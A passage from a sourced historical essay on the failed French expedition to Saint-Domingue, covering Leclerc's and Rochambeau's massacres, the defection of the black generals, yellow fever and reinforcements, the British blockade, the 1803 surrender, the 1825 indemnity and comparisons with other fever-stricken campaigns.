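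People feared re-enslavement even before the reports from Guadeloupe. Marie-Rose Masson had bought her freedom from a plantation manager, who died in the 1791 rising before he could make it official. The abolition of 1793 freed her anyway. Yet in July 1802 she wrote to her former owner in France and begged him to recognise the earlier purchase, which suggests she did not expect the general emancipation to last.

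In October Leclerc effectively confirmed such fears when he promised freedom to anyone emancipated in 1793 who would now fight for the French, and planters offered to have a notary record it. These people had already been free for nine years, so the offer made sense only if that freedom was about to end.

### How Leclerc destroyed his own reserve

Leclerc wrote that by August he had no moral authority left and could rely only on terror. He had 60 people hanged in Le Cap in one day. French officers also began executing colonial soldiers, often without distinguishing rebels from loyal men, which gave loyal soldiers a reason to desert.

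In September a column of colonial troops failed to return from an attack on Sans-Souci. Leclerc called the fighting a "war of colours" and noticed that his white units were losing more men than his black ones. In October two colonial battalions on an operation south of Le Cap fired on the French and Polish soldiers beside them.

Leclerc's suspicions therefore had some basis, but he acted on them by punishing soldiers who had stayed loyal. At Jacmel a few hundred black soldiers had stayed with the French when their comrades deserted. In early October he had them arrested and put aboard a ship for Port-au-Prince. By his own account, all but three strangled themselves in the hold. When part of a colonial brigade deserted at Le Cap, he arrested the 500 men who had not. He also ordered the arrest of Dessalines and Maurepas.

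Leclerc had already recommended a "war of extermination" to Decrès. In early October he told Napoleon that the French must kill half the people of the plains and all the black people of the mountains, men and women, except children under twelve. He also wanted to leave no person of colour in the colony who had ever worn an epaulette. The French would then start again with captives from Africa who had never known freedom in Saint-Domingue. Leclerc wrote this before the generals changed sides, so their defection cannot have driven him to the plan.

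On 13 October Pétion and General Clervaux, who were guarding the approaches to Le Cap, defected to Macaya with their men. They attacked the next night and took several forts on the edge of the town. Christophe marched on Port-de-Paix, Paul Louverture changed sides in the Artibonite, and Dessalines drove the garrison of Gonaïves onto its ships.

Leclerc responded by arresting the colonial troops who remained in Le Cap. He put 1,000 of them on ships in the harbour, where the French tied sacks of flour to their necks and pushed them overboard. Bodies washed up on the town's beaches for days. Girard lists executing enemies among the French navy's tasks. In early November a French officer estimated that his side had drowned nearly 4,000 colonial soldiers in a month. If he was right, that was about a third of the 12,000 men Leclerc had been paying in August. Most of the victims had not deserted,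 since the French could not easily catch those who had.

### Principle, fear or calculation

Any explanation of why the generals rebelled in October also has to cover why they did not rebel sooner. Belair, another of Louverture's former officers, started a revolt in mid-August and hoped the colonial troops would join. Dessalines refused to join and instead helped the French crush the revolt and capture Belair, whom the French executed.

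*I Have Avenged America* (Gaffield, 2025), a biography of Dessalines, portrays him as an abolitionist revolutionary. New Books Network's introduction to an interview with Gaffield about the book describes his "unwavering commitment" to destroying slavery, racism and colonialism. On this view, the image of Dessalines as a barbarian comes from slaveholders' fears. Dessalines's own explanation in October also appealed to principle. He wrote to the French commander at Saint-Marc that he was French and a friend of liberty, but could not calmly watch the French massacre black and mixed-race people.

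This is hard to reconcile with what Dessalines did in the summer, unless he was deceiving the French all along. The evidence that he was comes mainly from Michel Descourtilz, a French naturalist whom Dessalines's soldiers had held prisoner at Crête-à-Pierrot. Descourtilz claimed to have heard Dessalines tell the garrison in March that the French would fight well at first and then die like flies. In this account, Dessalines added that if he surrendered a hundred times, he would betray the French a hundred times, and that he would make his men independent in the end. Descourtilz also wrote that during the disarmament Dessalines secretly gave muskets back to their owners and stored ammunition.

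Both stories come from the same man, who published them years later, and Dubois suspects that later events affected his memory of the speech. If both are true, Dessalines had planned his betrayal from the start. That plan would not have required him to help destroy Belair, although Belair may have moved too early, and Dessalines may have been glad to lose a rival.

The case for fear is stronger, and what happened to the leading officers shows why:

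| Officer | Position in the summer of 1802 | Left the French | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pétion and Clervaux | Serving with the French forces | 13 October | Joined the rebels outside Le Cap |
| Christophe | Fighting rebels in the north | Mid-October | Became king of northern Haiti |
| Dessalines | Disarming cultivators and fighting rebels | Mid-October | Commanded the Indigenous Army |
| Paul Louverture | Serving under Leclerc | October | The French drowned his wife and children; Sans-Souci's followers later killed him |
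| Maurepas | Commanding Port-de-Paix | Never | The French drowned him and his family |
| Laplume | Serving in the south | Never | Stayed in French service |

The black general Laplume stayed loyal to the French and survived. Maurepas did not join his troops when they changed sides, but the French still killed him. The generals could not have known Maurepas's fate in mid-October, but they knew about Louverture's deportation, and news of the arrests at Le Cap and Jacmel would have travelled quickly. It is unclear whether Dessalines knew that Leclerc had ordered his arrest.

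The generals also had practical reasons to change sides. A rumour was circulating among the colonial troops that the French were preparing to leave, which would put anyone still serving them at the insurgents' mercy. The generals' own men were deserting in growing numbers, and a general without soldiers would have been of little use to either side. The fever made the choice easier, but it became urgent because the rebels in the hills gave deserters somewhere to go.

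Fear probably best explains why the generals changed sides in October. The French army was already in terrible condition in August, when Dessalines turned down Belair. It was weaker still by October, but by then Leclerc was also arresting loyal colonial troops in large numbers. The generals may have hated slavery throughout, and Dessalines may have always meant to turn on the French, but neither explains why he waited until October. Principle better explains why the people in the hills fought all summer, since they had no rank or pay from either side and had the most to lose if slavery returned.

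### Rochambeau and the Indigenous Army

Once in command, Rochambeau drove still more people into the rebellion. He had prisoners and civilians burned alive, crucified, drowned in sacks and suffocated with sulphur fumes in ships' holds. He bought dogs in Cuba and staged a show in the courtyard of Government House at Le Cap, where they were supposed to devour a black servant. The dogs took no interest until the servant's master cut open his stomach. In battle they did the French more harm than good. During a defeat near Port-au-Prince in March 1803, they attacked French soldiers who were running away. Hungry troops later ate many of the dogs.

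This violence turned France's remaining allies against it. Many free people of colour in the west and south had hated Louverture and welcomed Leclerc. Rochambeau attacked them as well, and most concluded they would be safer with the rebels. Pétion and Dessalines had fought on opposite sides in the war between Louverture and Rigaud only three years earlier. Dubois attributes their alliance to the French killings.

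By early 1803 the rebels were calling themselves the Indigenous Army. In March a Port-au-Prince newspaper argued that they must still want to be French because they fought under the tricolour. Pétion sent the article to Dessalines, who tore the white out of the flag and had the blue and red sewn together. In May rebel leaders met at Arcahaie, on the coast north of Port-au-Prince, and confirmed Dessalines as commander-in-chief. Haitians traditionally date their flag from this meeting.

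The union left out many of the people who had fought longest. Sans-Souci had spent months fighting off attacks that Christophe led for the French, and he refused to serve under him. Pétion and Dessalines tried to settle the quarrel, and Sans-Souci seems to have accepted Dessalines's authority. Christophe then invited Sans-Souci to a meeting and had him murdered. The Congos drove back Christophe's troops and killed Paul Louverture in revenge. Dessalines marched against them, but they withdrew deeper into the mountains and kept raiding his army.

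This conflict weakened the rebels in the north but did not save the French. The Congos were fighting the generals, but they had no reason to return to Rochambeau. Elsewhere, plantation workers joined the war in huge numbers. In one battle in the south, women formed the first wave of an attack, carrying bundles of brush so that the soldiers behind them could cross the trenches. French musket fire cut the women down.

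### French soldiers and the Poles

The French army's morale was also collapsing. According to von Grafenstein's summary, *Liberté, égalité, esclavage* (Girard, 2005) argues that many soldiers saw the expedition as a return to the old regime they had fought against in Europe. They had come for promotion, riches and an exotic island, and found something close to a war of extermination. Métral described officers and men who lived only for pleasure while the fever killed those around them. According to von Grafenstein, he also wrote that discipline had disappeared and each general recognised only his own authority.

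It is hard to say how much of this came from republican conviction. Men who expected to be dead within weeks had other reasons to stop caring about discipline, and Lacroix remembered losing comrades with a "stoic indifference". One officer, disgusted by the drownings, concluded that the French would never be masters of the country. But French troops kept fighting under Rochambeau for another year, and nothing suggests that large numbers joined the rebels for the sake of liberty.

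The Poles have a stronger reputation for doing so. They had enlisted with Napoleon hoping that France would help them win back their country. The French mocked them and spread rumours that they were cannibals, and French brutality appalled many of them. In October 1802 Dessalines wrote that many European soldiers had joined him because they too had taken up arms for liberty. Dubois thinks Dessalines meant Poles he had met while serving with the French.

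Dessalines had an obvious reason to exaggerate how many Poles changed sides, and he gave no number. The firmest figure in Dubois is 30 men from a single unit, whom Dessalines made into a guard of honour, according to one of their officers. That is about 0.6 per cent of the roughly 5,000 Poles who served in Saint-Domingue. Other units may have lost men in the same way, but the evidence doesn't show that many did change sides.

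Most stories about Poles in this war are about men who died on the French side. Christophe captured a group at Port-de-Paix and offered to exchange them for his orchestra, which was stuck in Le Cap. Leclerc refused, and Christophe executed them. In 1803 a Polish officer whose detachment was surrounded by some 3,000 insurgents wrote that he would kill himself rather than be captured. Two Polish regiments that landed at Tiburon in mid-1803 reportedly lost more than half their men to fever within ten days. The fever's incubation period makes that hard to believe, but the disease almost certainly killed many of them soon after they arrived.

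## Supply by sea, the British blockade and the French surrender

Rochambeau could keep fighting in 1803 only because ships from Europe went on bringing men to replace the dead. An army that loses a fixed share of its men every month will not disappear as long as new men keep landing. It moves towards the size at which monthly deaths equal monthly landings:

army size = men landing each month ÷ share of the army dying each month.

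If 2,000 men land and 10 per cent of the army dies each month, the army settles at 20,000 men, because 10 per cent of 20,000 is 2,000. If 20 per cent die each month, it settles at 10,000. Without landings, an army losing 10 per cent a month halves in just over six and a half months. The table shows an army that starts with 20,000 men.

| Share dying each month | Men landing each month | Size after six months | Size in the long run |
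|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 12,600 | 10,000 |
| 10% | None | 10,600 | 0 |
| 20% | None | 5,200 | 0 |

In this example, losing the landings does more damage than doubling the death rate, even within six months. But the example treats all soldiers alike. In Saint-Domingue, the death rate of an army cut off from Europe would have fallen over time, because a growing share of its men would have been immune.

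### The men France sent

The first wave was by far the largest. In his study of the navy's part in the expedition, Girard lists squadrons from seven ports carrying about 19,500 soldiers, slightly fewer than the 21,000 he gives elsewhere. Most arrived by mid-February 1802. The Dutch squadron stopped for a month in the Canary Islands and arrived 57 days after the fighting began, about three weeks before the epidemic started.

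After that, far fewer men came. By Murgueitio Manrique's count, 28,500 men had landed by 17 February and 40,061 by November, including some sailors. Arrivals between those dates averaged nearly 1,400 a month, but about 3,000 men died in each of August and September. If Leclerc still had some 15,000 Europeans in those two months, including the sick, he was losing a fifth of them every month. At that rate, 1,400 new men a month could have sustained an army of only 7,000. Another 16,000 followed under Rochambeau, or at least 2,000 a month until the last ship arrived in June 1803.

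*Island Luminous*, an online history of Haiti, puts the total number of men sent at between 44,000 and 48,000, with only 7,000 left by the end of the summer of 1803. *The Haitian Revolution* gives 408 ships and 80,000 troops, far above the other counts. The troop figure may include the ships' crews, since the Brest squadron alone had about 12,000 sailors.

Leclerc and Rochambeau both wanted reinforcements to arrive in large groups so that they could attack everywhere at once. But ten of the big warships that had carried the first wave needed extensive repairs when they got home, and Decrès, the navy minister, decided that using them as transports cost too much. He switched to small merchant ships, some of them former slave ships, which brought a few hundred men at a time. The 3rd Polish demi-brigade left Livorno in May 1802 on 14 of these ships. One sank in a storm, and some of the men spent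 the whole crossing on deck because there was no room below. They landed in September, at the height of the epidemic. A year later, one of their battalions had 20 men left out of 984.

The last transports were worse. Of the 962 men who sailed on three ships that arrived in June 1803, 299 died on the way. Girard notes that the last of these ships had a higher death rate than was usual on slave ships.

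Larger groups of reinforcements would have helped in battle but would also have given yellow fever more men to infect. The season in which troops arrived probably mattered more than their number. Those who reached Rochambeau in the winter of 1802–03 helped him retake Port-de-Paix and attack Léogâne. This recovery ended in March, when an attack on Petit-Goâve failed and yellow fever returned.

### Food from the enemy's suppliers

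Napoleon's armies in Europe lived largely off the country they marched through. In Saint-Domingue, where the defenders had burned much of the coast, his army needed food from overseas, and French merchants were too weak to provide it. Napoleon asked Britain to send supplies from Jamaica, but the British refused. Thomas Jefferson, the American president, assured him that American merchants would help.

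These merchants had profited from trading with Louverture, and many went on to supply the rebels as well. Leclerc thus depended for food on the same trade that brought his enemies weapons. Napoleon had also secretly told him to expel foreign merchants soon after taking over the colony, which would have cut off Leclerc's supplies. According to a short biography by Delage (2002), Leclerc was short of provisions as well as men by August 1802.

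The French navy did stop some of the arms trade. Large warships were useless for this because smugglers kept close to the shore, so the French armed small merchant vessels. By January 1803 they had 37 ships in the colony, and only four were ships of the line, the largest type of warship.

### A navy under army command

Girard argues that the expedition failed partly because Napoleon and the generals misused the navy. At first they had two-thirds of the French fleet, but they used warships as troop transports, although each needed a crew of about 600 and had little space for soldiers. To make room, Admiral Villaret-Joyeuse removed guns from some ships and reduced the crews of others. The 120-gun flagship, the Océan, sailed without naval gunners. Villaret-Joyeuse also forgot to bring pilots who knew the colony's harbours, and three ships of the line hit reefs.

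In May 1802 Leclerc declared himself sole commander of the naval forces and gave the general in each port authority over the ships there. The army jailed one captain for not reporting when he anchored. Admiral Latouche-Tréville, who took over the squadron when Villaret-Joyeuse went home, complained that he was expected to obey "a general who could be my son". He sometimes did not know how many ships he had.

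The worst mistake was keeping the crews in port during the epidemic. Officers had noticed that fewer men died once a ship reached cooler latitudes, and Latouche-Tréville begged Leclerc to let the ships cruise. Leclerc refused, apparently because he wanted sailors to run the same risks as soldiers. The Duguay-Trouin lost half her crew in one month. Leclerc also sent sailors to fight on land, although France had plenty of soldiers and few trained seamen. Fever and rebel attacks killed 14 of the 16 midshipmen from one ship who guarded a river near Le Cap. By October the three ships of the line at Le Cap each had 160 to 220 sailors, too few to leave harbour. Some captains filled their crews with black prisoners.

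France lost 8,000 sailors in the expedition. Girard estimates that 6,000 of them would have survived normal service. France had only about 80,000 sailors in total. By comparison, the French and Spanish fleets together lost 4,400 at Trafalgar in 1805.

The evidence that Leclerc made these losses worse is strong, since his own officers had proposed cruising as a remedy. Cruising would not have saved everyone, because the mosquitoes bred on ships too, but many more crews would probably have been fit to sail. Girard is less convincing when he suggests that the French should have attacked Jamaica, which had fewer than 5,000 soldiers. An attack before May 1803 would have restarted the war with Britain, and French soldiers would have faced yellow fever in Jamaica too.

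### The blockade, June to December 1803

In March 1803 Decrès warned Rochambeau that war with Britain was close. Rochambeau and Latouche-Tréville replied that unless France had a strong fleet there, the British would blockade the ports, the rebels would get supplies from Jamaica and France would lose the colony. Decrès still ordered most of the large ships home. He and Napoleon then stopped writing, and Rochambeau learned from Jamaica that the war had begun.

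British squadrons were off Le Cap and Môle Saint-Nicolas by late June. In two weeks they captured 45 French naval and merchant vessels. Captain Quérangal of the Duquesne, a ship of the line, had asked to leave Le Cap on 21 June, before the blockade was in place, but Rochambeau refused. Girard suspects that army officers wanted to keep the ships to carry away the fortunes they had made in the colony. When a storm drove the British off on 24 July, the Duquesne and two other ships left. The other two escaped, but the Duquesne, which had only enough men to work 12 of its 74 guns at a time, surrendered the next day.

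Captain Philippe Willaumez showed that a weak crew could still get away, though one frigate could not break the blockade. He had 120 men, half of them convalescents, on a damaged frigate when two British ships of the line chased him near Môle Saint-Nicolas. He kept close to the coast, where the bigger ships could not easily follow, fired into one of them from an angle where it could hardly fire back, and reached the port. The British had hit his ship 135 times.

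The blockade stopped replacement troops from arriving, although Napoleon had already lost interest and the last ships carried mostly deserters, invalids and foreign troops. Hunger hurt the garrisons sooner than the lack of replacements did. British ships seized neutral merchant ships heading for the besieged towns, sold powder and ammunition to the rebels and helped them capture the ports. A small French flotilla kept a supply route open between Le Cap and Monte Cristi, further east. In early November British sailors captured a vessel bringing 52 bullocks to Le Cap.

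British ships also allowed French garrisons to avoid surrendering to the rebels. Les Cayes and Fort-Dauphin surrendered in September. At Saint-Marc in early November, Dessalines threatened to kill the whole garrison, and 850 French soldiers surrendered to a British captain instead. They might otherwise have fought on, since they had good reason to fear what the rebels would do to them.

### Vertières and the surrender

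By mid-November Rochambeau held only two important ports, Le Cap and Môle Saint-Nicolas. On 18 November 1803 Dessalines's Indigenous Army defeated the French at Vertières and reached the edge of Le Cap. The date is a national holiday in Haiti.

In Girard's account, Rochambeau decided to evacuate after losing most of the ports and the battle. But on 17 November, the day before the battle, he seems to have asked Captain John Loring, who commanded the blockade off Le Cap, for permission to sail home. If so, he already considered the colony lost, and the battle mainly took away his chance to wait for better terms. Loring refused, and on 20 November Rochambeau agreed with Dessalines to leave within ten days.

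Rochambeau loaded his remaining 3,900 soldiers onto the ships in the harbour, along with thousands of refugees and much loot. He apparently hoped to slip past the British, but the wind was too weak. On 30 November Dessalines entered Le Cap with 8,000 men, according to *The Haitian Revolution*, and his gunners in the harbour forts prepared red-hot shot to burn any French ship that stayed. Rochambeau surrendered to the British, who took his soldiers to Jamaica, where 4,200 French prisoners were already living in terrible conditions on prison ships.

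Môle Saint-Nicolas held out for a few more days. Its commander, Louis de Noailles, escaped by slipping out at night and joining the British convoy coming from Le Cap. He died soon afterwards near Cuba.

### Independence and the killings of 1804

When Dessalines declared independence on 1 January 1804, French troops still held the Spanish side of the island. General Jean-Louis Ferrand, a survivor of the expedition, set up a government there that tried to restore slavery and destroy the new state. The Haitians failed to take Santo Domingo in 1805, and the French stayed until 1809.

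In 1804 Dessalines had most of the French residents who had stayed in Haiti killed. Conflits' *Dette coloniale*, an opinion piece hostile to French apologies for the colonial past, cites Girard's estimate of between 3,000 and 5,000 dead. It attributes the killings to Dessalines' fear of a French reconquest and the return of slavery. This fear was reasonable with a French army still across the border, but it doesn't explain why he killed people who posed no military threat. Revenge for Rochambeau's massacres was probably another motive. According to the same piece, the massacre later helped the French monarchy justify its harsh treatment of Haiti.

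### The sale of Louisiana

Napoleon sold Louisiana to the United States on 30 April 1803, but accounts differ on how far the disaster in Saint-Domingue caused the sale. *The 1802 Saint-Domingue Yellow Fever Epidemic and the Louisiana Purchase* makes the boldest claim that the army's real purpose was to invade North America through New Orleans and take control of the Mississippi valley, and that yellow fever ruined the plan.

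The claim about the army's purpose is doubtful. Napoleon's instructions to Leclerc concerned Saint-Domingue, and Girard lists an expedition to Louisiana among several separate ones France was preparing at the time. But if Napoleon wanted Louisiana mainly to feed Saint-Domingue, as Ott thought, it was worth much less to him without that sugar colony.

The sale of Louisiana came seven months before the French surrender, so Vertières cannot have caused it. The deaths of 1802 could have caused it, but so could the approaching war with Britain, which began less than three weeks after the sale. The British navy could have cut New Orleans off from France just as it cut off Le Cap, and the sale brought Napoleon money for the war. A French victory in Saint-Domingue would have given him a better reason to keep Louisiana but would not have made New Orleans much easier to defend. The epidemic probably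 made him more willing to sell, while the coming war explains why he sold that spring.

### The indemnity of 1825

France did not recognise Haiti's independence until 17 April 1825, and King Charles X demanded 150 million gold francs in return, to compensate the former owners of land and slaves. The baron de Mackau brought the demand with 14 warships and more than 500 guns, according to Al Jazeera's *المرسوم الأسود.. حكاية زمن بِيع فيه الإنسان لبناء رفاهية فرنسا* (2026). Yellow fever offered little protection against a fleet, which could bombard Haiti's ports and stop its trade without landing an army.

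The sum was about twice what the United States had paid for Louisiana. Haiti had to pay it in five equal instalments and halve its customs duties, according to a deputy's written question published by the Assemblée nationale. It could not afford this, so it borrowed from French banks and then owed both the indemnity and the interest on the loans. In 1838 France reduced the indemnity to 90 million francs. Haiti finished paying off the resulting debt in 1947 according to Al Jazeera, or in 1952 according to the deputy. Al Jazeera also cites a New York Times investigation that estimated Haiti's payments at $560 million in today's money and the lost economic growth at between $21 billion and $115 billion. The estimate of lost growth is much less certain because it depends on what Haiti would have done with the money.

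On the 200th anniversary of the demand, President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged that it had put a price on the new nation's freedom, in a statement published in Le Nouvelliste's *April 17, 1825* (2025). Reuters' *Macron announces joint Franco-Haiti commission to examine shared past* (2025) reported that he promised a joint commission of French and Haitian historians, which would make recommendations to both governments. He did not mention repayment. Haiti's national committee for restitution and reparations called his announcement a "very small step" and asked for a commission on restitution itself, according to Le Nouvelliste's *Macron’s Statement Draws Criticism from CNHRR* (2025).

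In May 2026 Macron said he would receive the historians' report in December and warned against "false promises" on reparations for slavery (Boursorama, *Esclavage*, 2026). In November, *Toussaint Louverture fait son entrée dans les programmes scolaires français du collège* (Fondation pour la mémoire de l'esclavage, 2026) still described the report as forthcoming.

The French National Assembly went further on 3 December 2026, passing a bill at first reading by 134 votes to none, with 49 abstentions, according to LCP's *Esclavage* (2026). The bill would create a committee to assess how much France owes Haiti for the indemnity and to study ways of returning it. It still has to go through the Senate, and it creates no right to compensation or automatic payment, according to ABC Color's *Diputado de Martinica celebra resolución de propuesta de daños por esclavitud* (2026). Haiti's government welcomed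 the vote. Its prime minister, Fils-Aimé, called it an important political signal but said it could not replace concrete measures to calculate and repay the debt, according to ABC Color's *Haití aplaude resolución de Asamblea francesa sobre daños derivados de trata* (2026).

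## Whether the fever decided the war

McNeill has said that yellow fever played "the decisive role" in the Haitian Revolution. He could mean that the fever was necessary for the French defeat, so that France would have won without it, or that it was sufficient, so that it would have driven the French out whatever the people of Saint-Domingue did. A cause can be necessary without being sufficient, just as a fire may need a match but won't start without fuel.

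The answer may also depend on which French failure we mean: the collapse of Leclerc's army by November 1802, Rochambeau's departure a year later, or Haiti's lasting independence. The fever could have been necessary for the collapse but not for the final outcome, because Britain would probably have gone back to war with France in 1803 even without it.

### Would France have won without the fever?

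The argument that France would have won without yellow fever starts from the French position in May 1802. Louverture and his generals had submitted, most of their troops were serving France, and Leclerc had completed two of the three stages of Napoleon's plan. If his men had stayed healthy, they could have occupied the whole colony, disarmed it and crushed any later revolt.

By May, France had won over the generals but had not defeated the population. The remaining stage of the plan was disarmament, which provoked the summer's risings. Leclerc had finished the easier part of the job, and by his own count more than a third of the soldiers who had landed by mid-February had already died or been wounded in doing it.

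A healthy French army would certainly have been much larger than the one Leclerc had by the autumn. In early May he reported about 17,400 European soldiers, including the sick. By Murgueitio Manrique's count, about 8,000 more arrived by November, and his estimates imply roughly 3,000 combat deaths over the same months. Without an epidemic, Leclerc would have had

17,400 + 8,000 − 3,000 = 22,400 men.

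By Geggus's figures, he had about 10,000 men left, many of them ill. If there had been few losses to replace, and Napoleon had therefore sent nobody after May, the total would have been 14,400.

Fighting alone would not have worn this army down. After the spring, combat killed about 500 men a month, while more than 1,300 reinforcements landed each month. A healthy army would have attacked more often and lost more men in combat, but those deaths would have had to rise to more than two and a half times that rate before the army began to shrink.

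It is harder to say whether 22,000 men could have held the colony. Louverture had governed it with about 20,000 regular soldiers, who were enough to put down the revolt of 1801 even though many cultivators hated his labour system. But his soldiers knew the country, and he could present himself as the defender of emancipation, so the French would have needed more men to keep the same control.

More healthy soldiers would also have made Leclerc less dependent on colonial troops and the black generals who led them. With 20,000 fit Europeans, he could have removed the generals over the summer, as his orders required. This might have caused a mutiny, but most of the generals had not reacted to Louverture's arrest in June, and they would have faced a much stronger army.

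Disarmament, the return to the plantations and the news from Guadeloupe would have given the cultivators the same reasons to rebel even without yellow fever. But they had been counting on disease to destroy the French, so they would have had less hope of winning, and some might never have risen. The fever therefore probably encouraged the revolt as well as weakening the French army.

The French did better in the war's two periods with little yellow fever. Between February and April 1802 they took the ports and much of the interior. In the winter of 1802–03 Rochambeau recovered some ground on the coast but did not regain the interior. By then he was leading what the epidemic had left of Leclerc's army against Dessalines and most of the former colonial troops. That winter's pause in the fever came too late to save the French, but we can infer less from it about what would have happened if the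 epidemic had never started.

Without the fever, France would probably still have controlled most of Saint-Domingue in the spring of 1803, though it would have faced a guerrilla war in the mountains. Renewed war with Britain would have endangered this control but might not have ended it quickly. Ferrand's small French force held on in Santo Domingo until 1809, even though Britain controlled the sea.

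A British conquest would not have freed the population either. Britain captured Martinique in 1809 and Guadeloupe in 1810 but later returned both to France, and slavery continued there until 1848. If France had crushed the revolt in Saint-Domingue, the same could have happened there. The fever was therefore probably necessary for the victory of 1803, and perhaps for Haiti's independence in the first half of the nineteenth century. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the French could have disarmed the colony, since they never came close to doing so.

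### Could the fever alone have driven the French out?

Other Caribbean garrisons suffered equally heavy losses and stayed. Geggus writes that a British expedition to San Juan in Nicaragua lost 77 per cent of its 1,400 men. Losses in St Lucia during the American War of Independence were apparently even higher, yet Britain held the island from 1778 until the peace treaty of 1783, which returned it to France. The British army that occupied French islands in the Seven Years' War lost men at a similar rate, and Britain gave those islands up by treaty too. In Saint-Domingue, the British stayed for five years despite their losses.

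An occupying army can survive such losses because its government can replace the dead and the survivors become immune. A few thousand immune soldiers, like the last British troops in Saint-Domingue, could have held the main ports indefinitely if nobody had attacked them, but they could not have held the whole colony against armed resistance.

The final French withdrawal was also a military defeat. Yellow fever had left Rochambeau with only 3,900 soldiers at Le Cap by November 1803, though many of them had presumably become immune. They left because Dessalines's army had reached the edge of Le Cap and British ships were cutting off the town's food supply.

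The revolt also increased the number of fever deaths. Leclerc kept asking for new soldiers, who had no immunity, because he had a rebellion to suppress, and the rebels made it dangerous to move men into the hills. If the colony had stayed quiet after May 1802, Napoleon would have had less reason to send thousands more men into an epidemic, and Leclerc could have spread out those he had. A historian who credits the Haitians only with the soldiers they shot therefore understates their part in the French losses.

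### Other armies in fever country

Heavy losses from disease did not always defeat an invader. Several armies with high death rates lost, but Britain captured Havana in 1762 despite losing two-fifths of its troops. In the table below, the figures for Cartagena, Havana and San Juan are from Geggus, and those for Yorktown and Venezuela are from McNeill. The New Orleans figure is from *The "Yellow Fever Plot"* (Turner, 2026), a review of disease and biological warfare in the American Civil War. The Cuban figure is less reliable because it comes from Vanguard's *Mosquito Empires*, a magazine review of McNeill's book.

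| Campaign | The invader's losses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cartagena, 1741 | 70 per cent of 12,000 British and American troops died | The attackers abandoned the siege |
| Havana, 1762 | 40 per cent of the British troops died of disease between June and October | Britain took the city and exchanged it for Florida in 1763 |
| San Juan, Nicaragua, 1780–81 | 77 per cent of 1,400 British troops died | The British took a fort and then abandoned it |
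| Yorktown, Virginia, 1781 | 54 per cent of the British army was dead or sick at the surrender | The British surrendered |
| Guadeloupe, 1802 | Yellow fever killed the French commander, Richepance, and many of his men | France won and restored slavery |
| Venezuela, from 1815 | Between 90 and 97 per cent of 17,000 Spanish troops died | Spain lost |
| New Orleans, 1862–65 | Yellow fever killed 11 people during the occupation | The Union kept the city |
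| Cuba, 1895–98 | Yellow fever killed a sixth of the Spanish soldiers within months of arrival | Spain lost after the United States joined the war |

Havana fell about ten weeks after the British landed. Disease had ruined their army by October, but they then only had to hold the city until diplomats exchanged it. The attackers at Cartagena had a similar task and lost more men, but they failed to take the main fort before sickness disabled them. Geggus doubts that yellow fever was the main cause of death at Havana. The camps were in the countryside and most of the fevers were intermittent, which suggests malaria. Havana therefore shows that an army could win despite terrible sickness, but doesn't clearly show that it could win despite yellow fever.

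Guadeloupe is the closest comparison to Saint-Domingue, since the French attacked both in the same year and for similar reasons. Richepance landed in early May 1802. About three weeks later the rebel leader Louis Delgrès, surrounded on a plantation, blew himself up with several hundred followers. The island was far smaller and had about a fifth as many people, and some of its black soldiers fought on the French side under Magloire Pélage. When Richepance died of yellow fever in September, no large rebel army remained to take advantage. In Saint-Domingue, Leclerc faced a larger, more mountainous country and people with ten years' experience of war, and the fever had time to destroy his army before he could defeat them.

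At Yorktown, disease hit the British harder partly because they had arrived earlier. Their commander, Cornwallis, thought the swampy site unhealthy but had orders to stay near the coast, and his men had been there since June. Washington and his French allies arrived in September, so mosquitoes had only about a month to infect them before the British surrendered. Many of the southern colonists had also grown up with malaria, and the New England troops fell ill only after the siege. Only about 500 of Cornwallis's men were battle casualties, but sickness alone would not have made him surrender. A French fleet had cut off his reinforcements, and an army was bombarding his camp.

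In Venezuela, Spain had to reconquer a large territory, and its general, Pablo Morillo, complained that the rebels refused to stand and fight because they were waiting for his army to die. McNeill thinks Spain should have sent its troops to Chile, Argentina or the Mexican highlands instead. He also suggests that the war made malaria worse. People ate about 95 per cent of the livestock, so the mosquitoes had fewer animals to bite and bit people instead. This is plausible, although he infers it from the mosquitoes' habits.

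Not all of Venezuela's defenders were resistant either. Simón Bolívar found that recruits from the cold Colombian highlands died when he brought them to Venezuela, so he recruited in the lowlands. People who had grown up in lowland conditions were better protected from disease, whichever side they were on.

Even with Morillo's enormous losses, Spain did not lose Venezuela until the early 1820s. As in Saint-Domingue, reinforcements from Europe mattered. In 1820 troops waiting near Cádiz to sail for America mutinied against the king, and Spain did not send the large force it had planned.

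Spain also held on in Cuba, where the reported death rate from yellow fever was much lower. Other diseases killed many more Spanish soldiers, and the rebels wore the army down, but it still occupied the main towns after three years. In 1898 the United States destroyed a Spanish fleet outside Santiago, and its army took the city less than four weeks after landing. So many American soldiers then fell ill that their generals asked to take them home at once. The Americans could win before the fevers disabled their army because their enemy had already been fighting for three years.

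### When the defenders counted on fever and it failed them

The Confederates expected yellow fever to retake New Orleans for them. Epidemics had struck the city in 1853, 1854, 1855 and 1858, and most of the northern troops who occupied it in 1862 had never had the disease. The Confederate general Mansfield Lovell planned to use 5,000 men to keep them shut in the city over the summer. According to one rumour, residents were deliberately keeping the streets filthy to bring on an epidemic.

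The Union commander, Benjamin Butler, hired many labourers to clean New Orleans, sent out inspectors and used steam pumps to remove stagnant water. His officials stopped ships 70 miles downriver. If they suspected a ship of carrying yellow fever, they held it for 40 days. Butler offered one of his doctors $1,000 a month for as long as the city stayed free of the disease. Turner reports two yellow fever deaths in New Orleans that year.

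Nobody yet knew that mosquitoes carried the virus, but Butler's measures would have kept out infected people and insects, and draining water may have removed some breeding sites. Luck probably helped in any single year, since the city did not have an epidemic every summer, but it is a weaker explanation for why there were only 11 deaths in the whole occupation.

Yellow fever was still deadly, but very few men caught it. Doctors across the Union army recorded 1,355 cases and 436 deaths, so nearly a third of recorded patients died. Lovell also lacked a force like the Indigenous Army that could have retaken the city if the garrison had fallen sick.

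Earlier infections gave the Confederate defenders some resistance to malaria, but the disease eventually hurt them more than the Union army because the Union had better access to medicine. Union doctors used about 19 tons of quinine, both to treat soldiers and to prevent infection. The Union blockade cut off the Confederate supply, and the price of quinine in the South rose from $5 an ounce to $500. Turner cites a report of more than 115,000 cases of malaria in the Confederate army in 1861 and 1862 alone.

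By 1809, seven years after losing an army to yellow fever, Napoleon had also learned to rely on disease. When a British army landed on the Dutch island of Walcheren that year, he wanted to oppose it "with nothing but fever". Turner describes him flooding land with brackish water to bring on malaria.

### Mosquitoes, Haitians and the question of credit

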